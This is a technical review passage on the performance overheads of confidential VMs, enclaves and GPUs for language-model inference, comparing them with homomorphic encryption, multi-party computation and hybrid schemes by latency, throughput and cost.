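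Generating the first token adds very little to startup time. Bodea and colleagues measured a time to first token of 31.8 milliseconds for Llama 3.1 8B in a confidential VM and 22.7 milliseconds in an ordinary one. That is a 40% increase, but the extra 9 milliseconds are negligible after a startup that takes tens of seconds.

### When loading becomes a recurring cost

If several models share a GPU that can hold only one of them at a time, the server must load weights again whenever it switches models. The VM stays up and needs no new attestation, but the repeated loading reduces throughput, just as slow decoding does.

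Martínez Ibarra and colleagues tested this with three models of 16 to 27 GB on one H100, in 20-minute runs. Latency was 20–30% lower without confidential mode, so turning it on raised latency by about 25–43%. It also reduced throughput by 31–41%, as noted earlier. Once a model had loaded, requests ran equally fast in both modes, so nearly all the loss came from swapping models.

The load times appear only in a chart, but the other results give a rough idea of the increase. Even without protection, the GPU spent less than half its time on inference. Combined with the difference in throughput, this implies that the server spent roughly 1.5 to 2.4 times as long per request on everything other than inference in confidential mode. Most of that time went to loading models, so this range is the best available indication of how much protection slows loading, and it is far below a 34-fold increase.

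Whether users notice depends on how long they are willing to wait:

| Deadline | Requests finished in time, confidential | Requests finished in time, unprotected |
|---|---|---|
| 40 s | 50% | 70% |
| 60 s | 70% | 85% |
| 80 s | Over 90% | Over 90% |

Larger batches spread the time for each model swap over more requests. Three scheduling methods that aimed for each model's most efficient batch size had much higher throughput than a fourth, which adjusted batch size to the arrival rate. But the fourth met more deadlines because requests spent less time waiting for a batch to fill. An operator who can predict demand would do better to give each busy model its own GPU.

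### A server that runs for ten minutes or a day

If a server exists for T seconds, including s seconds of startup, it spends a fraction s / T of that time starting up.

If protection adds 12.7 seconds for booting a 64 GB Intel VM, 8.3 seconds for attestation and 4.5 seconds for copying 59 GiB of weights, startup takes about 25 seconds longer. This total excludes memory acceptance, any decryption or hashing, and every stage without a published comparison, so the actual increase could be considerably larger.

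| Startup time | Share of ten minutes | Share of one day |
|---|---|---|
| 25 s, estimated addition from protection | 4.2% | 0.03% |
| 8.4 s, fastest load of GPT-OSS-120B | 1.4% | 0.01% |
| 36 s, fastsafetensors | 6.1% | 0.04% |
| 287 s, default load | 48% | 0.33% |

For the ten-minute server, the estimated addition is similar to the 4.9% average throughput loss that NVIDIA measured with short prompts on a B300. The two percentages would be equal for a server that ran for about eight and a half minutes. For a server that runs for a day, almost all of the overhead comes from lost throughput rather than startup.

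The choice of loader matters much more for short-lived servers. With the default loader, almost half of a server's ten-minute life would pass before the model was in GPU memory. A user whose request triggered the cold start would wait nearly five minutes, which many applications would treat as a failure.

Operators can avoid cold starts by keeping servers running between requests, but protection also increases the memory this requires. Ordinary hosts save memory by storing identical pages from different VMs only once. Niroula and colleagues point out that hosts cannot do this for confidential VMs, because each VM encrypts the same data with a different key. Fewer idle VMs then fit on a machine, so cold starts become more frequent.

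Running many AI agents in one confidential VM avoids much of this delay. The system built by Bodea and colleagues starts a new agent inside an already running VM in about 0.1 seconds, compared with 18 seconds to start a separate confidential VM. Their prototype did not yet include the hardware isolation between agents that the design calls for, which they estimate would slow the agents by at most 0.03%. The approach suits agents that share a model. A service whose users need different models would still have to load each model or reserve a GPU for it.

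## Inference on CPUs alone

Running a language model only on a CPU avoids the main overheads of a confidential GPU, which come from the bounce buffer, kernel launches and links between GPUs. Instead, the processor has to decrypt the weights every time it reads them from memory. In the Llama 2 tests by Chrapek and colleagues, TDX's overhead over bare metal rose from 5.5–10.7% on one processor to as much as 24% across two.

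### Memory encryption and address translation

At 16 bits per weight, the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 takes up about 13.5 GB, and each decoding step reads nearly all of it. A processor with eight channels of DDR5-4800 memory can read at most 307 GB/s, so generating one token for one user takes at least 44 milliseconds. An H100 NVL could read the same weights in about 3.5 milliseconds.

Memory encryption uses no CPU core time, but it slows memory reads slightly. Misono and colleagues measured an extra 16 nanoseconds per random read under both TDX and SEV-SNP. Peak read bandwidth fell by 10.0% under TDX and 3.9% under SEV-SNP.

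On a GPU, confidential mode adds a roughly fixed delay to each step. On a CPU, the added time grows with the amount of data read. If an unprotected step spends a share m of its time waiting for memory, and protection lengthens that wait by a fraction e, then

increase in time per token: R = m × e

TDX lowers memory bandwidth by 10.0%, so a step that only read memory would take 11% longer. The same calculation gives 4% for SEV-SNP. The percentage falls when a step does more arithmetic per byte, because reading then takes up a smaller share of the step. Using a larger model does not lower it, because reading time grows along with the rest of the step.

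Address translation adds a second delay. Programs use virtual addresses, which the processor converts into physical ones. In a VM it converts twice, first to the VM's physical addresses and then to the machine's. The processor caches recent conversions and looks up the rest in tables. Each cached conversion covers one page of memory, so larger pages need fewer lookups. The 13.5 GB of weights occupy about 3.3 million pages of 4 KB, 6,400 pages of 2 MB or 13 pages of 1 GB. Ordinary VMs have this delay too, but TDX restricts the page sizes available.

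### Enclaves and confidential VMs

Intel's older protection, Software Guard Extensions (SGX), covers a single process instead of a whole VM. The process runs in an enclave, a region of encrypted memory that even the operating system cannot read. When the program needs the operating system, for example to open a file, the processor must leave the enclave, saving its state and clearing caches.

Chrapek and colleagues ran the model under Gramine, a small library that takes the operating system's place inside the enclave and handles some requests without leaving it. They also gave SGX the largest possible enclave page cache, the protected memory that holds the enclave's code and data, because moving pages in and out of it is slow.

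TDX and SEV-SNP protect the VM and its operating system, so ordinary software runs unmodified. Chrapek and colleagues found this considerably easier for complex programs. But the customer has to trust more code and set up disk encryption separately, which Gramine does automatically.

### Llama 2 on one processor

The study used two servers with Intel Emerald Rapids processors. One had two 32-core Xeon Gold 6530s, and the other had two 60-core Xeon Platinum 8580s. The main single-processor test ran on the Gold server, with prompts of 1,024 tokens and answers of 128.

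| Set-up | Compared with | Overhead |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary VM | Bare metal | 1.8–5.4% |
| SGX enclave | Bare metal | 4.8–6.2% |
| TDX | Bare metal | 5.5–10.7% |
| TDX | Ordinary VM | 3.0–7.0% |

SGX had lower overhead than TDX because it ran directly on the machine, while TDX ran in a VM. SGX slowed the model about as much compared with an unprotected run on the bare machine as TDX did compared with an unprotected VM. A customer who runs an SGX enclave inside a rented VM would presumably have the virtualization overhead as well, which would remove most of SGX's advantage.

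TDX's 3.0–7.0% overhead over an ordinary VM is also consistent with the bandwidth measurements. Misono and colleagues used another Emerald Rapids processor, and their figures imply a maximum overhead of about 11% for a step that only reads memory.

Storing weights in 8 bits almost halved the time per token. It lowered TDX's percentage overhead for throughput but raised it for latency. Chrapek and colleagues attribute the increase to memory delays taking up a larger share of a shorter step. In every test on a single processor, tokens arrived faster than one per 200 milliseconds, the study's estimate of human reading speed.

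Five other models, all dense and with 6 to 8 billion parameters, had overheads of 3.1–13.1%. A mixture-of-experts model reads fewer weights per token, which makes it attractive for CPUs, but it also does less arithmetic. Based on the formula, there is therefore no strong reason to expect its percentage overhead to be very different for a single user.

Chrapek and colleagues traced each layer under TDX to find the sources of the overhead. Normalization layers had the highest percentage overheads but accounted for only 3% of the time in each block of the model. Most of the added time was in attention and in the large multiplications of the feed-forward layers, which move the most data. The researchers conclude that memory encryption is a major cause. However, those layers also need the most address translation, and the trace does not separate the two effects.

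The choice of serving software mattered far more than encryption. Without protection, vLLM took 50% longer than Intel's extension for PyTorch, and Hugging Face's library took twice as long. An operator who switches to faster software while moving a model into a confidential VM could easily end up with a faster server.

### Batch size, prompt length and AMX

Larger batches reduce the overhead on CPUs, as they often do on GPUs, but for a different reason. The processor does more arithmetic for each byte of weights it reads, so it spends a smaller share of each step waiting for memory. On the Platinum server, with prompts and answers of 128 tokens, TDX's throughput overhead for 8-bit weights fell from 9–11% with small batches to 6% or less at 64 requests. For 16-bit weights, it fell from 7–10% to 4–7% with large batches, with a low of 2% at 64 requests.

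With 64 requests, the overhead fell as prompts grew to 2,048 tokens, then rose again with longer prompts. The reversal is due to the KV cache, which grows by about 0.5 MB per token in the 7B model. At 2,048 tokens each, 64 requests need a 64 GiB cache, about five times the size of the weights. The processor reads this cache at every step and can't share those reads across requests as it does with the weights. Llama 3 8B needs a quarter as much cache per token, so on newer models the reversal should come at longer prompts.

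**Matrix instructions.** Recent Xeons have Advanced Matrix Extensions (AMX), instructions that multiply small blocks of numbers at once. *DualPace* (2026), which describes a system that shares decoding between a GPU and a CPU, cites measurements of AMX reaching 20 trillion operations per second on Sapphire Rapids, the generation before Emerald Rapids, and 40 trillion on the newer Granite Rapids. These speeds are up to 4.5 and 9 times those of AVX-512, the earlier vector instructions, respectively. For the main matrix multiplications in Llama 3.1 8B, AMX cut an RTX 4090's speed advantage over a 12-core Xeon from nearly 100 times to about 10 times.

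In Chrapek's tests with 16-bit weights, AMX improved speed by only 1–4% for small batches, which are limited mostly by memory, and by hundreds of percent for large ones. Chrapek also reports that AMX reduced TDX's overhead by up to 30% for latency and 2% for throughput. The reduction is surprising because faster arithmetic makes memory access a larger share of each step's time, which should raise the percentage overhead.

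Chrapek and colleagues suggest that AMX reduced traffic between the two processors used in the latency test. The overhead without AMX may also be higher because the study compares these runs with a VM that uses AMX, so the measured overhead includes the loss of AMX itself. AMX clearly improves speed, but the evidence that it reduces the overhead of encryption is weak.

Without AMX, 8-bit inference had a latency overhead of up to 1,700%, or 18 times the normal time per token, because Intel's software had no 8-bit version for the older instructions. This figure does not measure the overhead of encryption.

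### Two processors

Many servers have two processors, each in its own socket with its own memory. A core can read the other socket's memory, but more slowly, an arrangement called non-uniform memory access (NUMA). Software therefore keeps data near the cores that use it when possible.

TDX's overhead rose to 12–24% when inference ran across two sockets. Chrapek and colleagues attribute this to the hardware encrypting and checking everything that passes between the sockets, and to the TDX driver ignoring their instructions about which socket's memory to use. For the 70B model, TDX was faster than an ordinary VM given no such instructions but considerably slower than one that followed them.

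Page size also contributed to the overhead. TDX used 2 MB pages even when the researchers reserved 1 GB ones. In ordinary VMs, using 2 MB pages instead of 1 GB pages reduced performance by 3.2–5.2%.

On two sockets, TDX's overhead was 4–10% compared with an ordinary VM that also used 2 MB pages, not much higher than on one socket. Most of the increase to 12–24% must therefore come from virtualization and smaller pages, and encryption between sockets must account for less of it than in the first explanation. A customer who already rents a large VM with 2 MB pages should expect an overhead closer to 4–10%.

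SGX had much higher overheads, up to 230%, which means 3.3 times the original running time or a 70% loss of throughput. The enclave presented all memory as one region, so the program could not place data near the cores using it, and all the data could end up on one socket.

A related setting, sub-NUMA clustering, divides a single socket's memory into several regions. It normally helps machine learning, but the protection drivers did not support it, and turning it on raised the overhead from about 5% to 42%, so Chrapek and colleagues turned it off. They also got better results by giving the TDX VM only one of each core's two hardware threads.

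The ignored memory instructions and missing 1 GB pages are software faults, so later releases could fix them. Red Hat's *confidential virtual machines vs vms latency analysis* (July 2025) reported that AMD's SEV-SNP support was complete in the standard Linux kernel, while Intel's TDX support still needed upstream work. Chrapek's results therefore describe an early state of the TDX software. A November 2026 test by Li and colleagues does not show whether the faults remain, because it used a TDX VM with only eight virtual processors and did not vary the page size.

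For models that fit on one socket, the safest arrangement is to run a separate copy on each, which avoids traffic between them. Chrapek and colleagues say the 70B model does not fit in one socket's memory, although its 16-bit weights take up about 140 GB and the server appears to have had 256 GiB per socket. Loading may have needed extra space. Reading those weights takes about 225 milliseconds at the full memory speed of both sockets, so the model would miss the 200-millisecond target even without any protection.

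### AMD processors

Evidence on AMD CPUs is limited. Chrapek and colleagues did not test them, and the available SEV-SNP measurements cover either older kinds of language model or software other than language models.

Misono and colleagues provide the closest comparison. They ran BERT-Large, an early language model that analyses text but does not generate it, on a fourth-generation AMD EPYC and an Emerald Rapids Xeon. BERT processes a whole passage at once, so the test resembles prefill more than decoding.

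| Processor and VM size | Ordinary VM (examples/s) | Confidential VM (examples/s) | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMD, 32 virtual processors | 8.2 | 7.8 | 5% |
| AMD, 64 virtual processors | 14.0 | 11.7 | 16% |
| Intel, 28 virtual processors | 12.2 | 11.1 | 9% |
| Intel, 56 virtual processors | 21.6 | 17.7 | 18% |

The loss probably grew so much with the size of the VM mainly because threads were going to sleep. Memory encryption cannot explain that growth. When many threads share a calculation, those that finish early wait for the others, and an idle virtual processor hands control back to the host. Each handover takes longer in a confidential VM. On the Intel machine, the largest VM made about 99,000 calls to the host per second, and processor utilization fell from 88% to 74% under TDX.

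Making idle processors keep checking for work instead of sleeping cut the loss in the largest VMs to 2.3% on AMD and 4.3% on Intel. Because the processors then appear fully busy to the host, this approach suits a dedicated inference server better than a shared one. Chrapek and colleagues used Intel's threading library, which normally lets threads keep checking for work briefly before they sleep. This may be why their tests showed no comparable loss on one socket.

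Other SEV-SNP results range widely:

- *Parma* (2023), a study of confidential containers, found a 26% loss of throughput for NVIDIA's Triton inference server. The same study found an average overhead of 13% on a set of standard CPU benchmarks, with individual results from 1% to 38%.
- Rakeshginjupalli (2025), in *Generational Performance Leap for Azure Confidential Computing*, reports 8% for CPU-intensive work and 2% for memory-intensive work on fourth-generation EPYC. Microsoft and AMD commissioned the tests.
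- *Two-Way Confidential VMs (2cVM)* reports under 3% for a database held in memory.

When threads wait actively, a single-digit percentage loss is a reasonable guess for decoding on AMD. The bandwidth test suggests a lower overhead than on Intel, but Misono and colleagues measured average losses of 7.3% on AMD and 4.1% on Intel across a broader set of memory benchmarks. None of these tests covers the newest server processors, fifth-generation EPYC and Granite Rapids.

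### Protected retrieval

Many services look up documents before the model answers, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. The documents and search terms can be as sensitive as the prompt, so a private service has to protect the search system too.

Chrapek and colleagues ran an entire retrieval system, including its Elasticsearch database, inside TDX. They tested keyword search alone, keyword search followed by a model that reorders the results, and search by embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. TDX slowed these methods by 6–7%, about as much as it slowed text generation.

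If the database runs in a separate confidential VM, the documents have to cross a network. Misono and colleagues found that TDX cut peak network throughput by 60% in a demanding test, mainly because data had to pass through a bounce buffer. But retrieved passages are usually only a few kilobytes, and the round trip for a small message took 16–17 microseconds longer. TDX would slow the transfer of a large index between machines far more than it would slow ordinary searches.

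*A Reproducible Evaluation of Confidential Computing for AI Inference in Public Clouds* (Foschine, Takazono and colleagues, 2026) measured the step that turns documents into embeddings. Small confidential VMs on Google Cloud were faster than ordinary ones, by 11.5–13.1% with SEV-SNP and 4.8–5.9% with TDX. Encryption does not speed up a processor, and the researchers suggest that differences in storage, scheduling or the physical machines may explain the gains.

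This result is most useful as a measure of how much rented machines can vary. If two supposedly matched VMs can differ by 13%, with the confidential one faster, a single comparison between rented machines cannot establish an overhead of 5%. The same caution applies to the Azure figures for SEV-SNP, which also compare two types of rented VM.

### Cost per token against a confidential GPU

A GPU generates tokens much faster than a CPU but also costs more per hour. The cost of a million tokens is

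cost = hourly price × 1,000,000 / (3,600 × tokens per second)

so a CPU is cheaper whenever the ratio of the two prices exceeds the ratio of the two speeds.

Chrapek and colleagues compared TDX on one Platinum 8580 with a confidential H100 NVL, both running Llama 2 7B with 16-bit weights. With small batches, the H100 cost up to twice as much per token. The difference shrank with larger batches and disappeared at about 128 requests. If prices stayed the same, the H100's speed advantage over the CPU roughly doubled between the batch size where it cost twice as much and 128 requests.

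CPUs lose their cost advantage sooner with long prompts because prefill depends on arithmetic. At a batch size of four, the study reports that doubling the prompt took the H100 from costing 86% more than the CPU to costing 10% less. One doubling is unlikely to have done this. The CPU's cost per token would have to rise by a factor of about 2.1 relative to the GPU's, but doubling the prompt only roughly doubles prefill time, and generating the 128 output tokens takes nearly as long as before. The change probably spans several doublings, so its direction is more reliable than its size.

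The CPU costs use Google Cloud's spot prices in one US region, which are discounted rates for capacity that the provider can take back at short notice. The researchers assumed 128 GB of memory and varied the number of cores. They measured speed on their own server, so the cost estimates depend on a rented machine performing equally well.

The number of cores affects the cost per token because renting a VM with few cores still means paying for all 128 GB of memory, while cores beyond about 32 add little speed. At a batch size of 128, 32 cores gave the lowest cost. The researchers also suggest renting older Sapphire Rapids CPUs, which cost almost half as much and are up to 40% slower. At half the price and 60% of the speed, each token would cost 17% less.

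Encryption affects the choice between a CPU and a GPU much less than prices, batch size and prompt length do. If it reduced CPU performance by 10% and GPU performance by 7%, roughly the largest losses the study measured on a single CPU and a single GPU, their relative cost would change by only about 3%.

The main objection to the CPU's advantage is that it depends on leaving the H100 mostly idle. An operator with enough users could lower the GPU's cost per token by combining their requests into larger batches. The advantage matters more to a small organization that wants a private server for a few people, or to a service that keeps each customer on a separate machine. The comparison also left out cheaper GPUs because they had no confidential mode at the time, but NVIDIA's RTX PRO 6000 now has one.

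CPUs compare better with GPUs when the model does not fit in GPU memory. At 16 bits, the 70B model exceeds the H100 NVL's 94 GB by about 44 GB. Copying the excess through the bounce buffer at 10 GB/s would add more than four seconds to each decoding step, while two CPU sockets could in principle read the whole model from their own memory in about a quarter of a second. At 8 bits, the weights would take up about 70 GB and fit on the GPU, which would then be faster than the CPUs.

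## Hardware protection compared with cryptographic private inference

Two cryptographic methods can hide a prompt from a server without relying on protected hardware. Homomorphic encryption lets the server compute on encrypted data that it cannot decrypt. Secure multi-party computation (MPC) splits the data into random-looking pieces and gives them to parties who must not combine them. Both are far slower than confidential mode. With homomorphic encryption, the best 2026 results for models of 7 to 8 billion parameters are 33 to 97 seconds per output token, compared with about 8 milliseconds on a confidential H100.

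### Homomorphic encryption: heavy computation, little traffic

Most recent systems use CKKS, a scheme that packs thousands of numbers into one ciphertext. The server can only add, multiply and rotate the numbers inside a ciphertext (Jayashankar, Kim and colleagues, 2025, *Cerium*). Each ciphertext also allows only a limited number of successive multiplications before the server has to run bootstrapping, a long calculation that restores the ciphertext's capacity for more.

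The server holds the weights unencrypted, so most matrix multiplications combine plain numbers with encrypted ones. Attention takes more computation because it multiplies queries by keys, and both come from the encrypted prompt.

Softmax, normalization and activation functions need exponentials, divisions and square roots, which CKKS cannot calculate directly. The server uses polynomials instead. Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference*, give a bound on the polynomial degree d that is sufficient:

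d ≥ h × (C / τ)^(1/s)

Here h is half the width of the input range, τ is the largest allowed error, and C and s describe how smooth the function is. By this bound, doubling the range doubles the degree. Language models produce a few values far larger than the rest, which widens the range for every input. In *Scaling up Privacy-Preserving ML*, Park, Park and colleagues (2026) narrow the range by adding fixed tokens before the prompt and rotating the model's internal coordinates to spread out the large values. But the polynomial is accurate only within a range chosen in advance, and Fan and colleagues warn that test data cannot guarantee every real prompt will stay inside it.

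Softmax is hard to compute efficiently under encryption during decoding because it needs many exponentials but only one reciprocal, and the reciprocal's input can vary widely. *ROSETTA* (Yu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) reports that a softmax over 1,024 values took 44.1 seconds in CKKS and 57.9 seconds in TFHE, which handles one number at a time with lookup tables. Using CKKS for the exponentials and TFHE for the reciprocal took 22.2 seconds.

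Jayashankar and colleagues count 5,890 bootstraps when Llama-3-8B processes a 128-token prompt. They measure 19.5 milliseconds per bootstrap on an H100, so bootstrapping would take 115 seconds, about a third of the total run time.

Encryption also takes up a lot of memory. With the settings in *Cachemir* (Yu, Soto and colleagues, 2026), a fresh ciphertext is roughly 10 MB and holds 32,768 numbers, which would otherwise fit in 64 KB. The encrypted KV cache for 1,024 tokens of Llama-3-8B takes up 17 GB, about 130 times its unencrypted size.

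Network traffic is modest by comparison. If the client decrypts the model's output and chooses each token, probably less than 20 MB crosses the network per token. But the client first has to send the server evaluation keys, which Jayashankar and colleagues put at 10–50 GB. At 100 megabits per second, that upload takes between 13 minutes and just over an hour.

### Multi-party computation: many exchanges

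In a simple two-server protocol, one server holds x₁ and the other holds x₂, where x₁ + x₂ = x. Neither piece reveals anything about x by itself. Each server can add its own pieces without communicating. To multiply x by y, the servers use pieces of three numbers prepared in advance: random a and b, and their product c. They reveal x − a and y − b to each other, then calculate pieces of

xy = c + (x − a)b + (y − b)a + (x − a)(y − b)

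A whole matrix multiplication needs only one such exchange, since all its numbers can travel together. Softmax and activation functions need comparisons and other operations that take many exchanges in sequence. Das, Azad and Saxena (2026), in *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference*, a review of 62 systems, identify these functions as the main source of MPC traffic. The total time is roughly

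time = computation + rounds × network delay + bytes / bandwidth

*GPU-Accelerated Secure Inference for Drug–Target Interaction Prediction* (2026) points out that a GPU shortens only the first term. Batching spreads the second term over several requests, but each request still requires its own data transfer. If a 32-layer model needed 100 rounds per layer, network delay alone would add 0.3 seconds per token at 0.1 milliseconds per round, or 128 seconds at 40 milliseconds per round.

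The small model in the same paper needs 12,624 comparisons per input, and their keys take up more than 10 MB on each server, or about 800 bytes per comparison. Llama-3-8B applies its activation function about 459,000 times per token. At that size, even one comparison per application would require about 370 MB of keys per server for every token, before counting attention. Some protocols generate such keys in advance, so headline times can exclude key generation. *FuseFSS* (2026), which runs each of its two servers on an RTX PRO 6000, reports key generation separately from online time.

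PUMA, an early three-party system, took about five minutes to generate one token with LLaMA-7B. BumbleBee later reduced traffic in the two-party setting. Das and colleagues found that the largest model run under conventional cryptographic protection has 13 billion parameters. For a 70-billion-parameter model, they project minutes to hours of computing per token, with gigabytes of traffic during inference and terabytes during one-time set-up. The set-up figure is plausible because exchanging masked copies of 70 billion weights, at eight bytes each, would require sending 560 GB in each direction.

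Other designs use homomorphic encryption for the matrix multiplications and MPC for everything else. *EncFormer* (2026) does this between a client and a server. On BERT-base, it ran 3.5 times as fast as THOR, a purely homomorphic system from 2025. The client has to take part throughout, which a purely homomorphic system can avoid.

### Is homomorphic encryption 10,000 times slower?

Chrapek and colleagues put the overhead of homomorphic encryption at up to 10,000 times, but their examples are small image classifiers. Newer papers make it possible to check this figure with a language model. The table shows how long Llama-3-8B takes to process a 128-token prompt. The rows from *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) use an algorithm by Park and colleagues and add two public tokens.

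| Study | GPU | One GPU, encrypted | Eight GPUs, encrypted | Slowdown on one GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jayashankar and colleagues | A100 | 555 s | 111 s | 14,000× |
| Jayashankar and colleagues | H100 | 370 s | 62 s | 12,000× |
| Jayashankar and colleagues | B200 | 241 s | 43 s | 12,000× |
| Fan and colleagues | H100 | 366 s | – | 12,000× |
| You, Yang and colleagues | A100 | 157 s | 41 s | 3,900× |
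| You, Yang and colleagues | H100 | 94.5 s | 25.3 s | 3,200× |

(The slowdowns use unencrypted times of 0.02 to 0.04 seconds from Jayashankar and colleagues. Those times are rounded, so the ratios could be off by about a quarter.)

The 10,000-fold figure was therefore about right for the earlier systems but is roughly three times too high for the newest one. *SoK* (Al Badawi, Alexandru and colleagues, 2026), a review by cryptographers, also puts the gap at about four orders of magnitude.

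Most of the recent improvement on Llama comes from the algorithm. When You, Yang and colleagues ran Jayashankar's version of the model on one H100, their software took 10.61 seconds per layer and Jayashankar's took 10.57. Switching to Park's algorithm reduced the time for the whole model to 94.5 seconds. For BERT-base, the algorithm stayed the same, and the time fell from 602 seconds with THOR on an A100 to 24.6 seconds with the newer software.

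These comparisons are unusually direct. Das and colleagues found only one directly comparable pair among the 1,891 possible pairs of systems in their review.

### Tokens per second and cost

Generating text widens the gap because each new token needs another pass through the model. The table uses a price of $2 an hour for every GPU, the H100 rate assumed in *Inference economics of language models* (2025), although a B200 would cost more and an RTX 4090 less.

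| Protection and source | Model | Hardware | Tokens per second | Cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential mode, one request (Zhu and colleagues) | Llama-3.1-8B | One H100 | 123 | $4.50 |
| Confidential mode, 64 requests (Asad and Grunseid) | Qwen3-8B | One B200 | 6,805 | $0.08 |
| Homomorphic (Yu, Soto and colleagues) | Llama-3-8B | One A100 | 0.010 | $54,000 |
| Homomorphic (Park and colleagues) | Llama-2-7B | Eight RTX 4090s | 0.030 | $147,000 |
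| Homomorphic, client offline (Kanpak and Unat) | GPT-2 small | One H100 | 0.0018 | $302,000 |
| Three-party MPC (PUMA) | LLaMA-7B | Three CPU servers | 0.003 | – |

No two rows in the table match in both model and hardware, but the gaps are too large for these mismatches to change the ranking. A 500-token answer from the Cachemir system would take more than 13 hours and cost about $27. Even a confidential CPU is hundreds of times as fast. In Chrapek's tests, a single Xeon running a 7B model produced more than five tokens per second.

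The ratio depends heavily on how busy the confidential server is. Cachemir costs about 12,000 times as much per token as a confidential H100 serving one person, and several hundred thousand times as much as a confidential B200 serving 64 people. An encrypted service might also gain from batching, but Jayashankar and colleagues leave that to future work because each request needs so much memory.

The two fastest homomorphic results are also estimates. Yu, Soto and colleagues added up separately timed operations. Their encoded weights take up hundreds of gigabytes, far more than the A100's 80 GB of memory, and copying 300 GB to the GPU for each token would add roughly 10 seconds. ROSETTA is 1.5 to 2.1 times as fast as Cachemir.

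Park and colleagues timed one layer and multiplied the result by 32. They encrypted only the last 128 of up to 4,096 prompt tokens, so the server can read the rest. Their eight GPUs were only 15% faster than four (about 33 seconds per token compared with 38), so using four would cut the cost to about $84,000 per million tokens.

In most systems, the client must decrypt the scores for the next token, choose one and send it back encrypted. Kanpak and Unat (2026), in *Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding*, solve the harder problem of having the server choose the token while everything stays encrypted, so the client can go offline until the answer is ready. Letting the client choose would save only 2.2% of the server's time per token, so the system would still be slow.

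Slow bootstrapping is a more likely reason. Each token needs 1,072 bootstraps at 368 milliseconds each, which take up 395 of the 544 seconds per token. Jayashankar's bootstrap takes 19.5 milliseconds on the same type of GPU. The two use different settings, but switching to the faster bootstrap would in principle cut bootstrapping to about 21 seconds per token and the total to about 170 seconds.

### Protecting part of the work in hardware

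A hybrid design keeps private data inside a protected CPU and sends most of the arithmetic to an ordinary GPU in disguised form. *SpliTEE* (2026) traces the idea to earlier work by Tramèr and Boneh on other neural networks. It relies on a property of matrix multiplication:

(x + r)W = xW + rW

The CPU adds random noise r to the private data x. The GPU multiplies the result by the weights W, and the CPU subtracts rW to get xW. This works because multiplication by W is linear. Softmax and activation functions are nonlinear, so the CPU usually computes them itself.

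*SecureInfer* (2025) combines an Intel SGX enclave with an ordinary GPU and reaches 8.44 tokens per second. That is 4.7 times the throughput of the enclave alone, but 51% less than the GPU alone. Each transfer from the GPU to the CPU takes 0.2–0.3 milliseconds, and every layer needs several. Zhu and colleagues measured throughput losses below 9% for single requests on confidential Hopper GPUs, so this design makes most sense on GPUs without a confidential mode.

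The noise also has to hide the data properly. *Your Inference Request Will Become a Black Box* (2026) describes a method in which the confidential VM has no access to the model's weights. The VM sends the GPU a public m × d matrix, where m < d, and receives the product of that matrix and the weights. For each token, the VM makes the noise by combining the matrix's rows in secret proportions. It then uses the product to remove the noise from the GPU's result.

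That noise can cover only m of the d dimensions. The GPU's operator knows the public matrix and could look at the data in the other d − m dimensions, which have no noise. The paper describes its noise as covering the full space, which this construction cannot do unless another step adds more noise. Das and colleagues report that researchers have broken related schemes, recovering weights from a system that hid them by shuffling and prompts from a system that split the model.

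Other hybrids provide a statistical guarantee. SpliTEE uses differential privacy, which limits how much the noisy data can reveal. *Towards Confidential and Efficient LLM Inference with Dual Privacy Protection* (2025) runs an enclave on the client's machine. By default, it replaces each non-sensitive word with a probability of 0.3, which can change the answer.

### What each method protects

| | Homomorphic encryption | Multi-party computation | Confidential mode |
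|---|---|---|---|
| What the client must trust for secrecy | The mathematics and its own device | That the parties holding the pieces do not collude | The chip makers and the attested software |
| Are weights hidden from the machine's operator? | Usually not | They can be, if the servers hold them in pieces | Yes |
| Can the client detect a tampered computation? | Not without further proof | Only with protocols designed for dishonest parties | Yes, through attestation and hardware isolation |

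The second row matters to a company that rents GPUs to run its own secret model. In the homomorphic systems above, the server reads the weights in plaintext. Encrypting the weights as well would make every matrix multiplication the slower kind that attention already needs. These systems do hide the weights from the client, who receives only the output.

Das and colleagues review MPC protocols that remain secure when a party breaks the rules, though with considerable extra overhead, including Mosformer, for large transformers. Chrapek and colleagues' statement that neither homomorphic encryption nor MPC can prevent tampering is therefore too broad for MPC. It is fair for the homomorphic systems covered here, which assume that the server runs the calculation correctly.

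### The case for a slower guarantee

Jayashankar and colleagues argue that homomorphic encryption suits work where secrecy matters more than speed. It does not require trusting the server's hardware or software, or assuming that separate companies will not share data. A processor flaw could expose prompts in confidential mode, but a server using homomorphic encryption does not hold the decryption key. Their examples include genetic risk scores, fraud checks and searches through legal documents, where a wait of tens of seconds is acceptable.

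The usual objection to cryptographic private inference is that it is too slow for most services. *OTRO* (2026), a paper on hardware protection, calls the cryptographic methods too slow for interactive use. Al Badawi and colleagues, who work on homomorphic encryption, agree that it remains impractical for many user-facing applications.

Batch work such as legal discovery can tolerate a slow answer to one query, so volume is a bigger obstacle than delay. Suppose a law firm has a million passages to check, each about 100 words (128 tokens) long. At 94.5 seconds per passage, this would take 26,000 H100-hours and cost about $52,000. Eight GPUs would need four and a half months, longer than most firms could wait. One unprotected H100 could do the same work in about eight hours for less than $20, and confidential mode would add little to that.

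The medical example is stronger because a hospital may need only one short calculation per patient. If a record fits in 128 tokens and the output is a single score, a model of this size would take about a minute and a half on one H100 and cost around five cents.
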